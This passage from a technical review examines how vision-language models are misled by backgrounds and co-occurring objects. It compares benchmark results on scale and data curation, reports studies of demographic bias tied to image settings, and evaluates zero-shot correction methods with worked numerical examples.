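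These findings are consistent with the encoder also contributing to errors. An extra leg is easy to see, so miscounting the legs suggests a failure to use the visual evidence. A distant hydrant in a warehouse may be hard to recognise, and its surroundings could then affect how the encoder represents it. The Eiffel Tower example also runs in the opposite direction, with the object suggesting the wrong background. To find where the hydrant error arises, researchers could take street scenes that contain no hydrants and reconstruct them from a model's last layer. If the reconstruction had no hydrant but the model still reported one, the fault would probably lie in how the language model uses the image.

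These studies report results for only two models from 2026, Qwen3.5 and Gemma 4. The benchmarks of misleading cues tested models from 2023 to 2025, so their scores are a poor guide to how often current models make such errors.

### The same person in different places

Surroundings can also affect what a model writes about a person. In *Cultural Counterfactuals*, Howard, Su and Fraser (2026) generated pictures of people and used an image editor to place each person in several real photographs of places of worship, different countries, or homes and other settings at different income levels. The dataset has about 60,000 pictures. They tested eight models from 2024 and 2025, all with public weights.

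In one prompt, Howard and colleagues told the model that it had just hired the person for a tech job in San Francisco and asked what it would pay. The country in the background is a nuisance factor. They measured how far the offer in each setting differed from that person's average offer across all settings. This removes the effect of the person's appearance, provided the editor kept it the same.

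Qwen2.5-VL offered people about $5,300 more than their average when the background showed Germany, and $5,100 less when it showed Brazil. Regenerating the pictures barely changed the difference. Averaged over the five models that could identify the country at least 67% of the time, offers were $1,100 to $1,700 above the mean for Germany, China, the United States and France, and $600 to $3,100 below it for South Africa, Morocco, India and Brazil. The other three models followed no consistent pattern.

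The models may associate places with prices in general, as well as with the people in them. Several models suggested lower salaries for people in poorer settings, and also suggested lower rents for them when asked what rent to charge for an apartment in a stated location.

Other prompts produced hostile stereotypes. Howard and colleagues asked the models to complete a sentence about why the person had been arrested. Of the answers from Molmo, a 2024 model, that mentioned making weapons of mass destruction, a disproportionate 34.2% were for pictures with a mosque in the background. Excluding refusals, such stereotypes appeared in 3.5% of answers to the arrest prompt for religious settings. The setting also affected whether a model answered. InternVL3 8B refused the arrest prompt 93% of the time for people in high-income settings and 79% for those in low-income settings.

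## Do larger models or better data reduce the dependence?

Larger CLIP-type models are usually more accurate, as are those trained on more data, but researchers disagree about whether they also depend less on nuisance factors. Wang and colleagues found that larger models lost less accuracy on CounterAnimal's hard backgrounds. *Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias* (Sarridis, Kompatsiaris and Papadopoulos, 2026) tested 194 public models and found almost no relation between model size and accuracy on a test with two misleading cues.

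### CelebA and UrbanCars

The 194 models come from 16 families and have between 63 million and 3.6 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). They were trained on 24 datasets, which range from 13 million to 12.8 billion examples. Sarridis and colleagues measured each model's zero-shot accuracy on ImageNet and its worst-group accuracy on CelebA and UrbanCars.

CelebA consists of photographs of celebrities. The task is to tell whether a person's hair is blonde, and the nuisance factor is gender. Hair colour and gender together define four groups, and models typically do worst on blonde men, the smallest group.

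Each UrbanCars image is a composite of a car and two nuisance factors, a background and a second object. The car is classed as urban or country, the background is a city or the countryside, and the second object is typical of one setting or the other, such as a traffic light or a cow. These combinations make eight groups. *Inference Dynamics* (2026) reports that the second object matches the car's class with 95% probability and that the test set has 1,000 images, or 125 per group if they are evenly divided.

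Misleading backgrounds and co-occurring objects do far more harm together than separately. *Peel, Don't Whack* (2026) reports that a ResNet-50 trained on UrbanCars with class labels scored 98.5% on images like those in training. Its accuracy was 8.3 points lower when the background conflicted with the car, 10.1 points lower when the co-occurring object did, and 61.4 points lower when both did.

The earlier odds example helps explain this. Suppose each cue favours its usual class by 19 to 1. If the background points to the wrong class but the object points to the right one, the two cues cancel and the answer depends on the car. If both point to the wrong class, together they favour it by 361 to 1.

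Sarridis and colleagues did not train the 194 models on UrbanCars, so the results reflect associations the models had already learned. The word "urban" in a prompt could match a city background as well as a car, so the researchers named vehicle types instead, using compact, sports or sedan car for urban cars and truck, jeep or pickup for country cars.

### Correlations across 194 models

The table gives rank correlations, which compare the order of the models on two measures. A value of 1 means, for example, that the model with more parameters always scores higher, and 0 means there is no consistent tendency.

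| Property of the model | ImageNet accuracy | CelebA, worst group | UrbanCars, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of parameters | 0.68 | 0.48 | 0.05 |
| Size of training set | 0.59 | 0.57 | 0.41 |
| Number of patches per image | 0.70 | 0.52 | 0.27 |

Larger models tended to do better on ImageNet and CelebA, but not on UrbanCars. ImageNet accuracy correlated only weakly with performance on UrbanCars (0.27). Three models that scored between 83% and 85% on ImageNet had worst-group accuracies of 31.2%, 73.6% and 86.4% on UrbanCars.

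The result for size depends somewhat on the prompts. When Sarridis and colleagues used 80 standard sentence templates instead of one, the correlation between parameters and UrbanCars accuracy rose from 0.05 to 0.19. If the 194 models were independent, a correlation at least as far from zero as 0.19 would occur by chance only about 1% of the time, but 85 of them belong to one family and many share training data. Larger models may also differ from smaller ones in their data, patch size or training method, so the correlations do not isolate the effect of size.

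The correlation with data size has a similar problem, because some of the smallest training sets produced models that could hardly recognise anything. CommonPool is a collection of unfiltered web data in four sizes. Models trained on its 13-million-example version averaged 3.8% accuracy on ImageNet and 21.2% on the worst group of UrbanCars. The worst-group average rose to 40.7% with 128 million examples and 62.0% with 1 billion, but was 60.8% with 12.8 billion. The averages for models trained on LAION-400M and LAION-2B also differed little, at 60.3% and 62.2%. These averages mix different model designs, but they suggest that more data helps mainly when a model has had too little data to learn the task.

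### Models that differ only in size

To separate size from other properties, Sarridis and colleagues found 11 sets of models with the same family, training data, resolution and patch size, and made 26 comparisons between a smaller and a larger model. The larger model did better on ImageNet in 25 of them, by an average of 2.6 points. On average, it did 0.6 points worse on CelebA's worst group and 4.2 points worse on UrbanCars. The UrbanCars results varied widely, with the larger model better in 12 comparisons, worse in 13 and tied in one.

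The average for UrbanCars depends heavily on SigLIP and its successor, SigLIP 2. On average, the larger model did 14.9 points worse in the nine comparisons within these two families and 1.5 points better in the other 17. The comparisons also overlap, because one unusual model in a set of four affects three of the six pairs. The evidence that size makes CLIP-type models worse in general is therefore weak, although it is hard to dismiss for SigLIP.

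Worst-group accuracy can also fall for reasons unrelated to the surroundings. Suppose a model ignores backgrounds and second objects but mistakes 60% of urban cars for country cars, perhaps because few urban cars resemble the three types in the prompts. Its accuracy would be 40% on every group of urban cars, and so would its worst-group accuracy, without any spurious correlation. To detect a spurious correlation, we need to compare accuracy on cars of the same class in different surroundings.

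Sarridis and colleagues come closer to this with correlations for different kinds of UrbanCars images.

| Cues that conflict with the car | Correlation of accuracy with parameters | Correlation of accuracy with data size |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.52 | 0.53 |
| Background | 0.49 | 0.61 |
| Second object | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| Both | 0.16 | 0.54 |

They conclude that larger models get better at using context, which helps when the context is right but not reliably when it is wrong. This is plausible, but a correlation doesn't measure how much accuracy changes. The table also suggests that the second object matters more here than the background. When only the background was wrong, larger models did better almost as consistently as when nothing was wrong. They may have recognised the car better or relied on the second object, which still suggested the right answer.

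### CounterAnimal's results by size and data

CounterAnimal contains photographs of the same kinds of animal on backgrounds where one CLIP model did well (easy) and on backgrounds where it did badly (hard). The next table shows how many percentage points of accuracy other CLIP models lost from the easy to the hard backgrounds. DataComp-1B and DFN-2B are curated training sets. DataComp-1B contains pairs whose image and text matched well according to an existing CLIP model, and DFN-2B contains pairs chosen by a separate network trained to select good ones.

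| Image encoder | LAION-400M | LAION-2B | OpenAI's data | DataComp-1B | DFN-2B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | 20.9 | 20.0 | 16.5 | 16.1 | 14.4 |
| ViT-L/14 (larger) | 17.6 | 16.0 | 15.1 | 9.4 | 10.2 |

The larger encoder lost less accuracy than the smaller one with each of the five training sets. Using five times as much LAION data reduced the drop in accuracy by only 0.9 points for the smaller encoder and 1.6 for the larger one. Models trained on the curated sets had smaller drops than those trained on LAION-2B, even though one curated set, DataComp-1B, is about half the size of LAION-2B.

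Wang and colleagues conclude that larger models and better data help, but that more data alone does not. Their main comparison of data size uses OpenAI's data, DataComp-1B and LAION-2B, which differ in how their makers chose the pairs as well as in size. Within DataComp, the model trained on more data did better. A ViT-B/16 trained on a subset of about 140 million pairs scored 44.1% on the hard photographs, with a drop of 21.7 points, while one trained on the full set scored 64.2%, with a drop of 16.1 points. The second model also saw about ten times as many examples during training, counting repeats, so the improvement may not come only from the variety of the data.

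### Why the tests disagree about size

Five models trained on LAION-2B appear in both studies, so we can compare the tests directly. The table lists them from smallest to largest.

| Image encoder | CounterAnimal, hard photographs | CounterAnimal, drop | CelebA, worst group | UrbanCars, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | 53.2% | 20.0 points | 81.1% | 67.2% |
| ViT-L/14 | 66.3% | 16.0 points | 83.3% | 72.8% |
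| ViT-H/14 | 73.1% | 12.6 points | 84.4% | 48.8% |
| ViT-g/14 | 73.3% | 13.5 points | 78.9% | 70.0% |
| ViT-bigG/14 | 77.0% | 10.6 points | 87.6% | 78.4% |

For these models, the disagreement comes mostly from ViT-H/14. The other four also improve on UrbanCars, though unevenly. With about 125 images per group, a score near 50% has a standard error of about 4.5 points, so sampling error is unlikely to explain why ViT-H/14 scores 24 points below ViT-L/14. ViT-H/14 may predict one class too often, or it may rely more on the surroundings. Wang and colleagues did not test SigLIP models, which account for most of the harm from larger size on UrbanCars.

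The number of nuisance factors probably also matters. CounterAnimal groups its photographs by background alone. In the UrbanCars images where only the background conflicts with the car, accuracy has a correlation of 0.49 with model size, which is consistent with CounterAnimal's results. The two studies disagree most on images where a second object is also misleading, which CounterAnimal does not isolate.

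Natural photographs may also favour larger models because an arctic fox on grass often has its summer coat, and a larger model may be better at recognising the fox in either coat. The larger model's accuracy would then drop less even if it relied on the background as much as a smaller one. In UrbanCars, the same kinds of car appear in every combination of surroundings, so the composites control for appearance much better. However, pasted cars and cows may look odd in ways that affect some models more than others.

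Results on COVAR, the set of photographs edited to have new backgrounds, give some support to this explanation. Agarwal and colleagues tested the L, H and bigG models trained on LAION-2B. Accuracy rose slightly with size, from 59.7% to 60.2% and 61.6%, while the background caused 16.9%, 16.4% and 17.8% of the errors. Multiplying these shares by the error rates gives background-driven errors on 6.5–6.8% of the pictures for all three models. These figures are approximate because the method can miss background errors between similar species, but they show no benefit from size.

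### When a small drop is misleading

A model's accuracy drop on CounterAnimal can also be small because the model recognises very little. A model trained on about 1.4 million pairs from DataComp had almost no drop, since its accuracy was close to zero on both groups. The accuracy of another, trained on about 14 million pairs, fell from 25.9% to 11.7%. This drop of 14.3 points was smaller than the 16.0 points for ViT-L/14 trained on LAION-2B, but the model lost more than half of its correct answers, while the larger ViT-L/14 lost about a fifth.

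The multimodal language model LLaVA-1.5 had a similar result when it chose among 20 labels. It was right on 40.1% of the easy photographs and 30.1% of the hard ones, a drop of 10.0 points. OpenAI's ViT-L/14 model had a larger drop in the same test, 14.3 points, but was right on 72.1% of the hard photographs.

Wang and colleagues therefore also used effective robustness, which compares a model's accuracy on the hard photographs with the accuracy expected from its results on the easy ones. They report that increasing model size and curating the data still help more than adding data.

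The benefit of curation looks modest by this standard. A ViT-B/16 trained on the curated DFN-2B dataset scored 85.0% on the easy photographs and 70.6% on the hard ones. OpenAI's larger ViT-L/14 scored 85.4% and 70.3%, and the still larger ViT-H/14 trained on LAION-2B scored 85.7% and 73.1%. Curation allowed a much smaller model to reach about the same accuracy, but the drop from easy to hard photographs was no smaller than expected for a model that accurate. Curation seems to have improved overall recognition more than it reduced the dependence on background.

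### How much does curation help?

Both studies recommend better data. On CounterAnimal, better data helps regardless of which model is used to choose the backgrounds. When Wang and colleagues chose them using an ImageNet model, ViT-L/14 lost 15.8 points when trained on LAION-2B, 11.8 on DataComp-1B and 11.2 on DFN-2B. Larger models helped less consistently in that version. Among the LAION-2B models, the large ViT-g/14 lost 16.3 points, almost as many as the much smaller ViT-B/16 (16.5).

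Sarridis and colleagues emphasise a 25-point gap on UrbanCars between DFNDR-2B, a curated dataset, and CommonCrawl-2.5B, which they describe as unfiltered. They attribute the gap to curation alone, but other pairs of similarly sized datasets give little support to that claim. The table shows average worst-group accuracy, with the more curated dataset first in each pair.

| Training sets | UrbanCars | CelebA |
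|---|---|---|
| DFNDR-2B and CommonCrawl-2.5B | 78.7% and 54.1% | 78.0% and 77.7% |
| DFN-2B and LAION-2B | 62.8% and 62.2% | 73.3% and 76.0% |
| DataComp-1B and CommonPool-1B | 62.0% and 62.0% | 81.1% and 52.7% |

On each test, curation made a large difference in one of the three pairs, but which pair it was depended on the test. These averages also compare different mixtures of models. Most of the DFNDR-2B models seem to belong to MobileCLIP2, a family with its own design, and the dataset supplements its image-text pairs with the outputs of other models. The gap may therefore come from the design or the extra training signals as well as the filtering.

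The label "unfiltered" is also doubtful, because the CommonCrawl models' accuracy on ImageNet is similar to that of MetaCLIP, whose developers selected 2.5 billion pairs from CommonCrawl and balanced them by topic. With a ViT-B/16 encoder, the CommonCrawl models scored 70.8% on UrbanCars, compared with 61.2% for DataComp-1B. With ViT-B/32, the scores were almost equal, at 69.2% for CommonCrawl and 70.4% for DataComp-1B.

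Only six of the 194 models were among the top 20 on both CelebA and UrbanCars. One of them, a ViT-H/14 trained on DFN-5B, a larger curated set, had worst-group accuracies of 87.0% and 84.8%. But the six also include the ViT-bigG/14 trained on the only loosely filtered LAION-2B, and a ViT-B/16 from the SigLIP 2 family, so neither strict curation nor a large model seems necessary to rank high on both benchmarks.

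### Smaller patches

An encoder that divides pictures into smaller patches can represent more detail in a small object. ViT-B/32 divides a 224 × 224 pixel picture into 49 patches, and ViT-B/16 divides it into 196. Sarridis and colleagues found that the larger patches lowered UrbanCars accuracy in six of seven matched comparisons, and by 6.8 points on average across all seven. They found no clear effect on CelebA, where a face usually fills much of the picture.

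CounterAnimal shows the same pattern. With LAION-2B, the drop was 24.2 points for ViT-B/32 and 20.0 for ViT-B/16, although choosing the backgrounds with a ViT-B/32 model may have inflated the first figure. On COVAR, Agarwal and colleagues traced 23.6% of errors to the background for ViT-B/32 trained on DataComp-1B, and 14.2% for ViT-B/16 trained on the same data. For OpenAI's models, the share was slightly lower for ViT-B/32 than for ViT-B/16 (14.0% and 15.6%), but higher when the object was small (38.2% and 33.9%).

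Higher resolution also gives the encoder more patches. In 25 matched comparisons, it raised worst-group accuracy on UrbanCars by an average of 3.4 points and made almost no difference on CelebA. On CounterAnimal, raising the resolution of OpenAI's ViT-L/14 from 224 to 336 pixels reduced the accuracy drop from 15.1 to 13.2 points.

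## Can the dependence be reduced without retraining?

Most people who use a CLIP-type model download it already trained, so they can't change its size or its training data. They can change the prompts, edit the vectors that the encoders produce, or alter the picture and how the image encoder processes it. Researchers have tried all three, mostly on Waterbirds, a dataset of birds pasted onto water and land backgrounds.

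### Naming the background in the prompt

In the ideal model derived earlier, naming the background in every prompt cancels the effect of how often each class appears there. The user would need to know the background of each picture, so PerceptionCLIP, the method of An and colleagues, has CLIP estimate it. Let S(y, z; x) be CLIP's score for picture x with a prompt that names class y and background z, such as "a photo of a landbird, on water". The first step estimates how probable each background is:

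p̂(z | x) = Σ_y exp(S(y, z; x)/T) / Σ_z′ Σ_y exp(S(y, z′; x)/T)

The second step classifies the picture once for each background and weights the results by these probabilities:

p(y | x, z) = exp(S(y, z; x)) / Σ_y′ exp(S(y′, z; x))

ŷ = argmax_y Σ_z p(y | x, z) · p̂(z | x)

Setting T above 1 makes the estimated probabilities more even, so the result suffers less when CLIP gets the background wrong. An and colleagues found that a T of 3 or 5 usually worked best. With T = 1, the method adds up exp(S) over all backgrounds for each class and picks the class with the larger total. If these values are 6 for a waterbird on water, 8 for a landbird on water and 1 for either bird on land, the totals are 9 for landbird and 7 for waterbird, so the method picks landbird.

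The table shows worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds with three kinds of prompt. The longer list adds more specific backgrounds, such as "in forest".

| Image encoder | Class only | Class with land or water | Class with longer list |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 16.1% | 16.1% | 35.7% |
| ViT-B/32 | 47.3% | 66.1% | 60.3% |
| ViT-B/16 | 26.8% | 16.1% | 41.1% |
| ViT-L/14 | 44.6% | 44.9% | 61.1% |

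Naming only land or water clearly helped one encoder, made almost no difference to two, and lowered ViT-B/16's score by more than 10 points. The longer list helped all four, but it cut ViT-B/32's average accuracy from 87.3% to 78.6%. One likely reason for the difference is that the land backgrounds in Waterbirds are all forests, which few people would caption "on land".

ViT-B/16's three scores match 15, 9 and 23 correct answers out of 56. The training split has 56 waterbirds on land, so An and colleagues probably tested on that split. The failure is then a net loss of six pictures and may not be a stable property of the encoder. Peng, Xie and colleagues (2025) also tried PerceptionCLIP on a ViT-B/16 in *Representation-Level Counterfactual Calibration for Debiased Zero-Shot Recognition*. Listing land and water as backgrounds raised worst-group accuracy from 50.9% to 55.5%, and listing more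 specific backgrounds raised it to 66.7%. For ViT-B/32, the more specific backgrounds did worse than land and water in both studies. The best list evidently depends on the encoder, and a user without labelled test pictures cannot tell which list to choose.

Some of the benefit may come from adding any text at all. An and colleagues altered ImageNet pictures in 13 ways, for example by blurring them or turning them upside down. Naming the alteration in the prompt raised accuracy by 1.16 points on average, but a random string of characters raised it by 0.64 and a wrong description by 0.57. For brightened pictures, the random string helped more than the correct description (1.2 points against 0.6). CLIP could tell brightened pictures from unaltered ones only 57–59% of the time, against 50% for guessing, so this approach looks less promising for lighting than for background.

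### Choosing a prompt for each picture

A user who doesn't know what might mislead the model can't name it. Ye, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *SAGE*, therefore choose among 80 general-purpose templates instead. For each picture x and template j, their method computes a separation score,

σⱼ = maxᵢ s(x, tᵢⱼ) − minᵢ s(x, tᵢⱼ)

where tᵢⱼ is template j filled in with class i. It then classifies the picture with the template that has the highest score.

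Ye and colleagues argue that a template tied to the background brings the two classes' scores close together, so a wide gap is a sign of a good template. On CelebA, templates with wider gaps tended to have higher worst-group accuracy in all five models they tested. However, SAGE measures only the size of the gap, and a strong background association can also produce a wide gap in favour of the wrong class. Suppose that, for a landbird on water, one template gives similarities of 0.30 for waterbird and 0.25 for landbird, while another gives 0.27 and 0.28. SAGE would pick the first template because its gap is wider, and would misclassify the bird.

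SAGE raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 36.7% to 44.9%, averaged over the five models. Picking a template at random gave 40.1%, so about 40% of the gain came from moving away from the default template. With ResNet-50, SAGE reached 41.3%, which was below both a random template (45.8%) and the average of all 80 templates (48.4%).

### Removing a direction from the embedding

If the background affects an embedding mainly along one direction, deleting that direction should remove its influence. Consider embeddings with only two coordinates. The first describes the object and is positive for waterbirds, and the second describes the background and is positive for water. Let the text embeddings be (0.6, 0.8) for "waterbird" and (−0.6, −0.8) for "landbird", so that both depend more on the background than on the bird. A picture of a landbird on water has the embedding (−0.6, 0.8). Its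 similarities are

waterbird: (−0.6)(0.6) + (0.8)(0.8) = 0.28
landbird: (−0.6)(−0.6) + (0.8)(−0.8) = −0.28

and the model answers "waterbird". Deleting the background coordinate turns the picture into (−0.6, 0). The scores become −0.36 for waterbird and 0.36 for landbird, which is the right answer.

In a real embedding the background has no coordinate of its own, so the user has to estimate its direction, usually from the text embeddings of prompts such as "a photo of a water background". If v is a vector of length 1 in that direction, projection replaces an embedding u by

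u′ = u − (u · v) v

*Debiasing Vision-Language Models via Biased Prompts* (2023) removes several unwanted directions at once from the text embeddings. Unless the method rescales the vectors afterwards, this gives the same scores as removing those directions from the image embeddings, because u′ · t = u · t′, where u is an image embedding, t is a text embedding, and the prime marks the edited vector.

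Projection fails when the estimated direction overlaps with the object's direction. A direction estimated from a prompt about water may well overlap in this way, because CLIP learned from captions and pictures in which water and waterbirds appear together. Suppose the estimate is (0.8, 0.6) instead of the true (0, 1). The landbird on water is at right angles to this estimate, so the projection leaves it unchanged and the model still misclassifies it.

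The same projection can also turn a correct answer into a wrong one. A clearer picture of a landbird on water, at (−0.96, 0.28), initially scores −0.35 for waterbird and 0.35 for landbird. Its component along the estimated direction is −0.6, so the projection moves it to (−0.48, 0.64), where it scores 0.22 for waterbird and −0.22 for landbird. This halves the bird coordinate and more than doubles the water coordinate. For the earlier picture, projection corrects the answer only if the estimate is within about 37 degrees of the true direction.

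*Debiasing Vision-Language Models via Biased Prompts* tries to improve the estimate with pairs of prompts that should mean the same thing if the background is ignored, such as "a waterbird on land" and "a waterbird on water". The method finds the directions in which the pairs differ and shrinks the text embeddings along each by a factor of 1/(1 + λσ²), where σ measures how much the pairs differ in that direction and λ sets the strength. This calibration seems to help. When Wu and Cai (2025) tested it with ViT-L/14 in *SegDebias*, worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds was 45.3% without correction, 61.4% with plain projection and 68.8% with calibration.

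RoboShot, introduced in *Zero-Shot Robustification of Zero-Shot Models* (2023), prompts a language model with only a description of the task to identify features that might help or mislead a classifier. It then removes the misleading directions from the embeddings by projection and strengthens the helpful ones. The paper acknowledges that these directions are imperfect and also contain other components, which is the overlap problem in the example.

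In Ye and colleagues' tests on Waterbirds, RoboShot raised the mean worst-group accuracy of five models from 36.7% to 41.5%, but lowered their average accuracy from 84.1% to 71.4%. But worst-group accuracy fell from 41.0% to 27.6% for ResNet-50 and from 50.0% to 38.3% for ALIGN, a CLIP-type model from Google. The deleted directions may have carried information about the birds, although the strengthened directions could also have caused these losses.

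*PRISM* (2025) learns the projection instead of calculating it from a few prompts. A language model writes descriptions of each class in different scenes, and the projection is trained to bring the embeddings of same-class descriptions closer together. Like the other methods that estimate directions from text, this assumes that a change of scene moves text and image embeddings in similar directions. However, Lyou and colleagues found that changing the picture style shifted image embeddings markedly but hardly moved text embeddings.

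### Shifting the embedding

Projection deletes every difference along the chosen direction, including differences between two pictures that both show water. A method called TIE, by Lu, Chai and Wang, shifts the picture by a fixed amount instead:

u′ = u − λ vₐ

where vₐ is the text direction for the picture's background a. In the example, shifting the landbird on water by 0.8 against the water direction also gives (−0.6, 0), but two pictures with water would keep their distance from each other. The drawback is that the method must know which background each picture has. If it treated this picture as a land picture, it would move it the other way, to (−0.6, 1.6), and make the error worse.

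Much of TIE's success depends on being given the correct background for every test picture. A variant called TIE* has CLIP guess the background instead. Hasanebrahimi, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested both in *Density-Aware Translation of Spurious Correlations in Zero-Shot VLMs*. TIE raised ViT-L/14's worst-group accuracy from 31.9% to 78.8%, while TIE* raised it only to 61.6%. For ResNet-50, TIE raised it from 35.4% to 53.0%, while TIE* lowered it to 34.1%.

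Hasanebrahimi and colleagues' own method corrects the similarity scores instead of moving the embedding. They point out that CLIP's embeddings are spread unevenly, so that landbirds on water lie closer on average to the waterbird prompt than waterbirds on land do. Their correction works as follows:

1. For each of the four groups, such as landbirds on water, the method selects 56 typical pictures from the training split.
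2. It compares the new picture's distance to its nearest neighbours in each group with the distances those neighbours have to one another. The ratio D is about 1 if the picture fits into the group and larger if it is an outlier.
3. It divides the picture's similarity to the group's prompt by D to the power of λ, and does the same for the other groups.
4. It predicts the class with the highest corrected score, where each class also has a score averaged over its backgrounds.

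With ViT-L/14, this raised worst-group accuracy to 83.3%. A version that has CLIP guess the backgrounds of the reference pictures reached 79.8%.

Hasanebrahimi and colleagues use 224 labelled pictures, including all 56 training pictures of waterbirds on land, but call their method zero-shot because it doesn't change the model. The labelled pictures probably decide most of the answers. On Waterbirds they set λ to 10, so a D of 1.1 instead of 1 divides the score by about 2.6, while two prompts with similarities of 0.28 and 0.30 differ by only 7%. At that setting, the method is more like a nearest-neighbour classifier than a zero-shot one. A fairer comparison would include a simple classifier trained on the same 224 pictures.

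### Editing the picture

The most direct way to stop a background from misleading CLIP is to mask it. In *BiPrompt*, Gupta, Das and Sethi (2026) report that masking the background raised ViT-B/32's worst-group accuracy from 42.0% to 90.4% for spiders and crabs, and from 66.4% to 87.2% for camels and deer. The gain on Waterbirds was smaller, from 40.0% to 51.5%.

Wu and Cai also found a limited effect on Waterbirds. Given the bird alone, ViT-L/14 had a worst-group accuracy of 56.5%. "Waterbird" and "landbird" are much rarer words than "crab" and "camel", so CLIP's choice between them may often be uncertain even without a misleading background. If so, part of the worst-group error comes from the class names and would remain after a perfect correction for background.

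An empty background may also favour one of the classes. SegDebias, Wu and Cai's method, tries to make the background neutral in four steps:

1. The user specifies which part of the picture matters, here the bird.
2. An object detector finds the bird, and a segmentation model traces its outline.
3. The method repeatedly adjusts the pixels outside the outline until the background by itself is equally similar to every class prompt, to within 0.001.
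4. It puts the bird back and classifies the result.

This raised ViT-L/14's worst-group accuracy from 45.3% to 71.6% and its average from 84.4% to 88.2%. The result depended on what filled the background. Random noise lowered worst-group accuracy to 33.9%, while placing the bird on a different, randomly sampled noisy background gave 64.3%. The smaller encoders gained less on the worst group, and their average accuracy fell. ViT-B/16's worst-group accuracy rose from 25.8% to 36.4%, but its average dropped from 79.8% to 74.8%.

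BiPrompt adjusts a few parameters for each test picture. It rewards the model for giving the same answer with and without the background, and penalises it when the background alone leads to a similar answer. With ViT-B/32, BiPrompt reached 66.6% accuracy on the worst group of Waterbirds, only slightly above the 65.3% that Gupta and colleagues report for SEraser, the method BiPrompt builds on.

Segmentation doesn't require a list of possible backgrounds, but it can't do much about lighting or the camera, because they also change the bird's pixels.

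### Removing attention heads that encode location

Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt (2023), in *Interpreting CLIP's Image Representation via Text-Based Decomposition*, look for the parts of the image encoder that represent the background. Each layer of a ViT encoder contains several attention heads, which gather information from the image patches and add their outputs to a running total. The final embedding is therefore the sum of one term per head and some smaller terms. Most of it comes from the last four layers, which contain 64 heads in ViT-L/14.

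To find out what an attention head encodes, Gandelsman and colleagues compared its outputs for many pictures with 3,498 short descriptions. Their algorithm picks the description whose direction explains the most variation in the head's output, removes that direction and repeats the search. One head's top descriptions included "Urban park greenery" and "Cozy home interior", so it appears to encode the type of place. The researchers read these lists and picked out the heads that seemed to encode location. They then replaced each of those heads' outputs with its average over a dataset, so that it no longer depended on the picture.

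For a ViT-L/14 trained on LAION-2B, this raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 47.7% to 72.9%. Removing ten random heads raised it to 57.7% in the best of five attempts, so the labels clearly helped, but some of the gain might come from removing almost any heads. The improvement was smaller for ViT-B/16 (from 45.6% to 57.5%, against 52.3% with random heads) and for ViT-H/14 (from 37.2% to 43.3%, against 37.0% with random heads).

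### Counterfactual calibration

Peng and colleagues use the same decomposition to separate object from background within each picture. They calculate how much each patch contributes to the embedding and compare that contribution with the class names. Patches that match a class well count towards an object vector o, and patches that match none of the classes count towards a background vector b. The score for class c is then

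(1 − λ) · [s(u, t_c) − κ s(b, t_c)] + λ · (1/M) Σₘ [s(αo + (1 − α)bₘ, t_c) − κ s(bₘ, t_c)]

The first bracket is the ordinary similarity minus part of the score the background would get by itself. In the two-dimensional example, b is (0, 1), which has a similarity of 0.8 with "waterbird" and −0.8 with "landbird". With κ = 0.5, the waterbird score falls from 0.28 to −0.12 and the landbird score rises from −0.28 to 0.12, so the prediction changes to the correct answer, "landbird". The second bracket combines the object with M other backgrounds bₘ and averages the results, as if the bird had been photographed in many places. These backgrounds can come from a separate set of scene photographs, other test pictures, or written scene descriptions.

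The method can be used without knowing which backgrounds are misleading, but it may count some background patches as part of the object. It will do this with water patches if they match "waterbird" well. Researchers have found background patches in Waterbirds that match the class prompt better than the bird does.

The results on Waterbirds are nevertheless among the best. ViT-L/14's worst-group accuracy rose from 52.5% to between 80.8% and 85.7%, depending on where the other backgrounds came from. For ViT-B/16 the range was wider, from 67.1% to 82.7%. The best source of backgrounds differed between encoders, so a user would have to guess or tune that setting too.

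Results are less encouraging on UrbanCars, where the background and a second object can each mislead the model. The table gives Peng and colleagues' results for ViT-B/16. There are two classes, so guessing would score 50%.

| Method | Both cues match the car | Background conflicts | Second object conflicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 82.0% | 37.2% | 70.0% |
| PerceptionCLIP | 79.6% | 46.4% | 68.0% |
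| Removal of location heads | 58.0% | 50.8% | 52.8% |
| Counterfactual calibration, described scenes | 89.6% | 48.0% | 78.0% |

Counterfactual calibration improved all three scores, but the model still did no better than guessing when the background was misleading. Removing heads gave the highest accuracy on those pictures only because it brought every score close to 50%. The heads that encode location in this model probably also carry information it needs to recognise cars.

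### Comparing the methods

The table gives worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds before and after each correction. "Class names" means prompts that mention only the two kinds of bird.

| Method | Tested by | Prompts for classification | Information used besides class names | ViT-B/32 | ViT-L/14 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PerceptionCLIP, land or water | An and colleagues | Class and background | Possible backgrounds | 47.3% → 66.1% | 44.6% → 44.9% |
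| PerceptionCLIP, longer list | An and colleagues | Class and background | Possible backgrounds | 47.3% → 60.3% | 44.6% → 61.1% |
| SAGE | Ye and colleagues | Class names, one of 80 templates | None | 27.5% → 46.0% | 27.6% → 47.8% |
| RoboShot | Ye and colleagues | Class names | Suggestions from a language model | 27.5% → 39.3% | 27.6% → 48.1% |
| Calibrated projection | Hasanebrahimi and colleagues | Class names | Possible backgrounds | 41.4% → 55.0% | 31.9% → 58.9% |
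| TIE | Hasanebrahimi and colleagues | Class names | Background of every test picture | 41.4% → 71.4% | 31.9% → 78.8% |
| TIE* | Hasanebrahimi and colleagues | Class names | Possible backgrounds | 41.4% → 61.2% | 31.9% → 61.6% |
| Density-aware correction | Hasanebrahimi and colleagues | Class names, and class with background | 224 pictures with known class and background | 41.4% → 75.1% | 31.9% → 83.3% |
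| SegDebias | Wu and Cai | Class names | Relevant object, segmentation model | 41.5% → 50.2% | 45.3% → 71.6% |
| BiPrompt | Gupta and colleagues | Class names, adjusted for each picture | Segmentation model | 40.0% → 66.6% | 32.9% → 60.1% |
| Removal of location heads | Peng and colleagues | Class names | Heads labelled by hand | 34.6% → 38.6% | 52.5% → 75.3% |
| Counterfactual calibration | Peng and colleagues | Class names | Photographs of other scenes | 34.6% → 79.2% | 52.5% → 82.1% |

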